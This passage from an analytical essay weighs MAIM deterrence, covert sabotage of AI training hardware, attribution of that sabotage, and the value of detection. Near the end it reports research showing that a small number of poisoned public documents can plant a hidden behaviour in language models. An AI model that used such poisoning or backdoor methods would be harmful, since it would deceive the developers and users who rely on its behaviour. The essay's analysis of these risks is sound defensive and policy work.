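Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. This answers only half of the objection, because even if abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe, treating sabotage as a normal response makes each misreading more harmful.

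Abecassis objects that the red line is too blurred to enforce. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of this shift are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. Abecassis also finds the case for inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

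Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But AI systems could take over a company's research without outsiders noticing, which is not true of a national blackout.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because a state that races anyway has to spend heavily on protection and may choose less dangerous methods. They also deny RAND's charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and say the phrase better describes the attempt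 to dominate everyone else.

A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows why the nuclear comparison is weak. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ is a fixed cost of acting. Take $I = 5$ and $D = 100$. If the strike has an even chance of success, winning must be worth more than 110. If the chance is one in ten, it must be worth more than 950. Credible retaliation therefore makes a first strike very unattractive. In the paper's AI race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and this restraint disappears.

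Hendrycks and Khoja don't rely on retaliation, since a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded. Their proposal therefore depends on whether sabotage can stop a project, which Abecassis doubts. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet reached only a fraction of the centrifuges at Natanz. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese players routinely used covert sabotage against each other. Both projects slowed down without stopping, though he admits the sample is limited.

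Newer replies have moved further from MAIM. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research, unless an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Finding and repairing hidden damage would be part of both strategies, whereas under MAIM too much protection could itself be a provocation.

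### A warning that nobody receives

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. This may be true, but the state still has to know that it faces sabotage. They also say that if talks fail, a rival will learn from the first attacks that it has crossed a line. But the rival won't learn this if its engineers mistake the sabotage for ordinary hardware failure and return the failed GPUs to the manufacturer.

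Damage that passes for wear must also stay fairly small. Suppose a project needs 24 months of computing. A cluster that runs 5% slow would take 25.3 months, a delay of five to six weeks. The six-month delay in Delaney's second step would require the cluster to run 20% slow for the whole project, and few operators would accept that as normal. Early hardware failures could cause a longer delay if replacements were scarce, but a shortage would also give the owner a reason to investigate why so many parts were failing.

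The table shows how the effect changes with what the victim believes.

| What the victim concludes | Likely response | Value as a deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wear | Replace parts and carry on | None, apart from the delay |
| Sabotage by an unknown party | Spend more on security | A general warning, with nobody to negotiate with |
| Sabotage by the state responsible | Back down, negotiate or retaliate | The message arrives, but may cause escalation |
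| Sabotage by the wrong state | Accuse or retaliate against an innocent party | The message goes astray |

A saboteur could solve the problem by privately admitting what it had done, but it would lose its deniability, and proving the claim might expose its access to the cluster. A state could also bluff by claiming responsibility for ordinary failures. Delaney mentions a similar bluff in which China claims to have planted malicious code in an American training run. The claim alone might make the United States distrust its own model. An operator with good maintenance records and independent measurements would be much better able to call such a bluff.

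### From deliberate damage to a guilty state

Establishing that damage was deliberate is mostly an engineering problem, but identifying the state responsible usually takes other evidence, such as intercepted messages, a captured agent or a link to an earlier operation. Help Net Security notes that cyber intrusions and attacks on cooling and power controls leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. Saboteurs also have an incentive to imitate another state's methods.

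Suppose an audit finds a 34% chance of sabotage. Intelligence analysts think that if it was sabotage, there is a 60% chance that state A was responsible, a 25% chance that state B was, and a 15% chance that no state was involved. An accusation against state A then has a 20% chance of being correct (0.34 × 0.60). If better measurements raise the probability of sabotage to 93%, that chance rises to 56%. Even if sabotage were certain, the chance that the accusation is correct would be only 60%, unless the new evidence also helped to identify the culprit.

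An operator should therefore report the two judgements separately. A government that hears only "93% likely to be sabotage" may treat its usual suspect as 93% likely to be guilty.

Uncertain attribution still deters some attacks, because the saboteur can't be sure of escaping blame. Banerjee and Aarne say the diplomatic consequences of being caught and the risk of retaliation constrain states. They add that states have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to use them on a minor target. Delaying a training run by a few weeks might not justify using one.

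### What better detection would change

Good detection may stabilise relations between states by preventing false alarms and making hidden sabotage less attractive. If an operator can show that a bad batch of components caused its failures, its government has no reason to blame a rival. If the operator finds real sabotage early, the attacker gains less time and is more likely to be exposed. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that clandestine cyberattacks had already compromised it. Both sides might then expect to win, but detection could correct that mistake before either acted on it.

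Better detection could make conflict between states more likely. A government can live with unexplained failures, but once auditors call them sabotage, it may face pressure to respond before it knows whom to blame. Better detection could also take away a rival's quietest option. A state that believes its survival is at stake might then turn to overt cyberattacks or missiles instead of giving up. Delaney makes a version of this argument when he lists policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. He suggests that AI companies stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without physical strikes.

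For a cluster operator, the stabilising argument seems stronger. Criminals, disgruntled employees and any other state could attack an unmonitored pump controller, not only a rival that wants to send a measured warning. The escalation argument also requires a rival willing to attack a nuclear power openly, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. Still, that argument gives governments a reason to decide in advance who will review evidence of sabotage, and to wait for separate evidence of who did it before publicly accusing anyone.

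Monitoring can also create a smaller risk. Detailed records of power use and job schedules may reveal how a developer trains its models, so sharing them with foreign inspectors could help a rival catch up, as Arnold fears. But inspectors may need only the readings from the affected equipment to verify that damage is real.

### How likely is hardware sabotage beside other means?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning training data as the main way to tamper with an AI model. An outsider can place malicious text on public websites without entering the developer's network. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the attacker can't be sure the text will survive the developer's filters, and poisoning the private data used later in training usually requires an insider. Banerjee and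 Aarne rank direct changes to a model's parameters lower, because comparing the model with saved checkpoints would expose most of them.

The report didn't cover attacks on training infrastructure, so this ranking doesn't show that poisoning is more likely than hardware sabotage. The reasons behind the ranking are still relevant, because poisoning public data needs no access, while slow hardware damage requires control of equipment for months. However, a hidden behaviour in a model is of little use to a state that only wants to delay the model's development. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would carry out sabotage at present because they see no urgent race between the United States and China and don't think AI is essential to developing weapons yet. They expect attacks if AI becomes as strategically important as critical infrastructure.

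The Maryland and Sandia model in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) covers a wider range of possible targets. It maps how a country's AI capability depends on accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. In the model, a shortage of any of these leads to investment, but new capacity arrives only after a delay. The model is qualitative, doesn't rank these resources as targets, and leaves out data poisoning and compromised chip supplies.

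Its most useful lesson for a defender is that a site's scarcest resource limits how much computing it can do. If a site has only enough electricity to run 90% of its GPUs, losing 5% of the GPUs doesn't reduce its computing, but losing 5% of its electricity does. An operator should therefore monitor whatever is hardest to replace, which may be a transformer or a chiller rather than a GPU.

Clancy and Naugle also describe an overt alternative to covert sabotage, Iran's attack of 1 March 2026 on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and the damage caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible military targets, and then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. It did not carry out these threats. The source of the threats was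 clear, unlike that of hidden damage. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about whether MAIM would work, because Clancy and Naugle mention no demand that anyone slow down AI research.

In peacetime, a state that wants to slow a rival's AI would probably try export controls, espionage and ordinary cyberattacks before it tried to wear out hardware. Hidden hardware damage makes the most sense for a state that already has access to the equipment, wants a modest delay and does not intend the damage as a signal to the rival.
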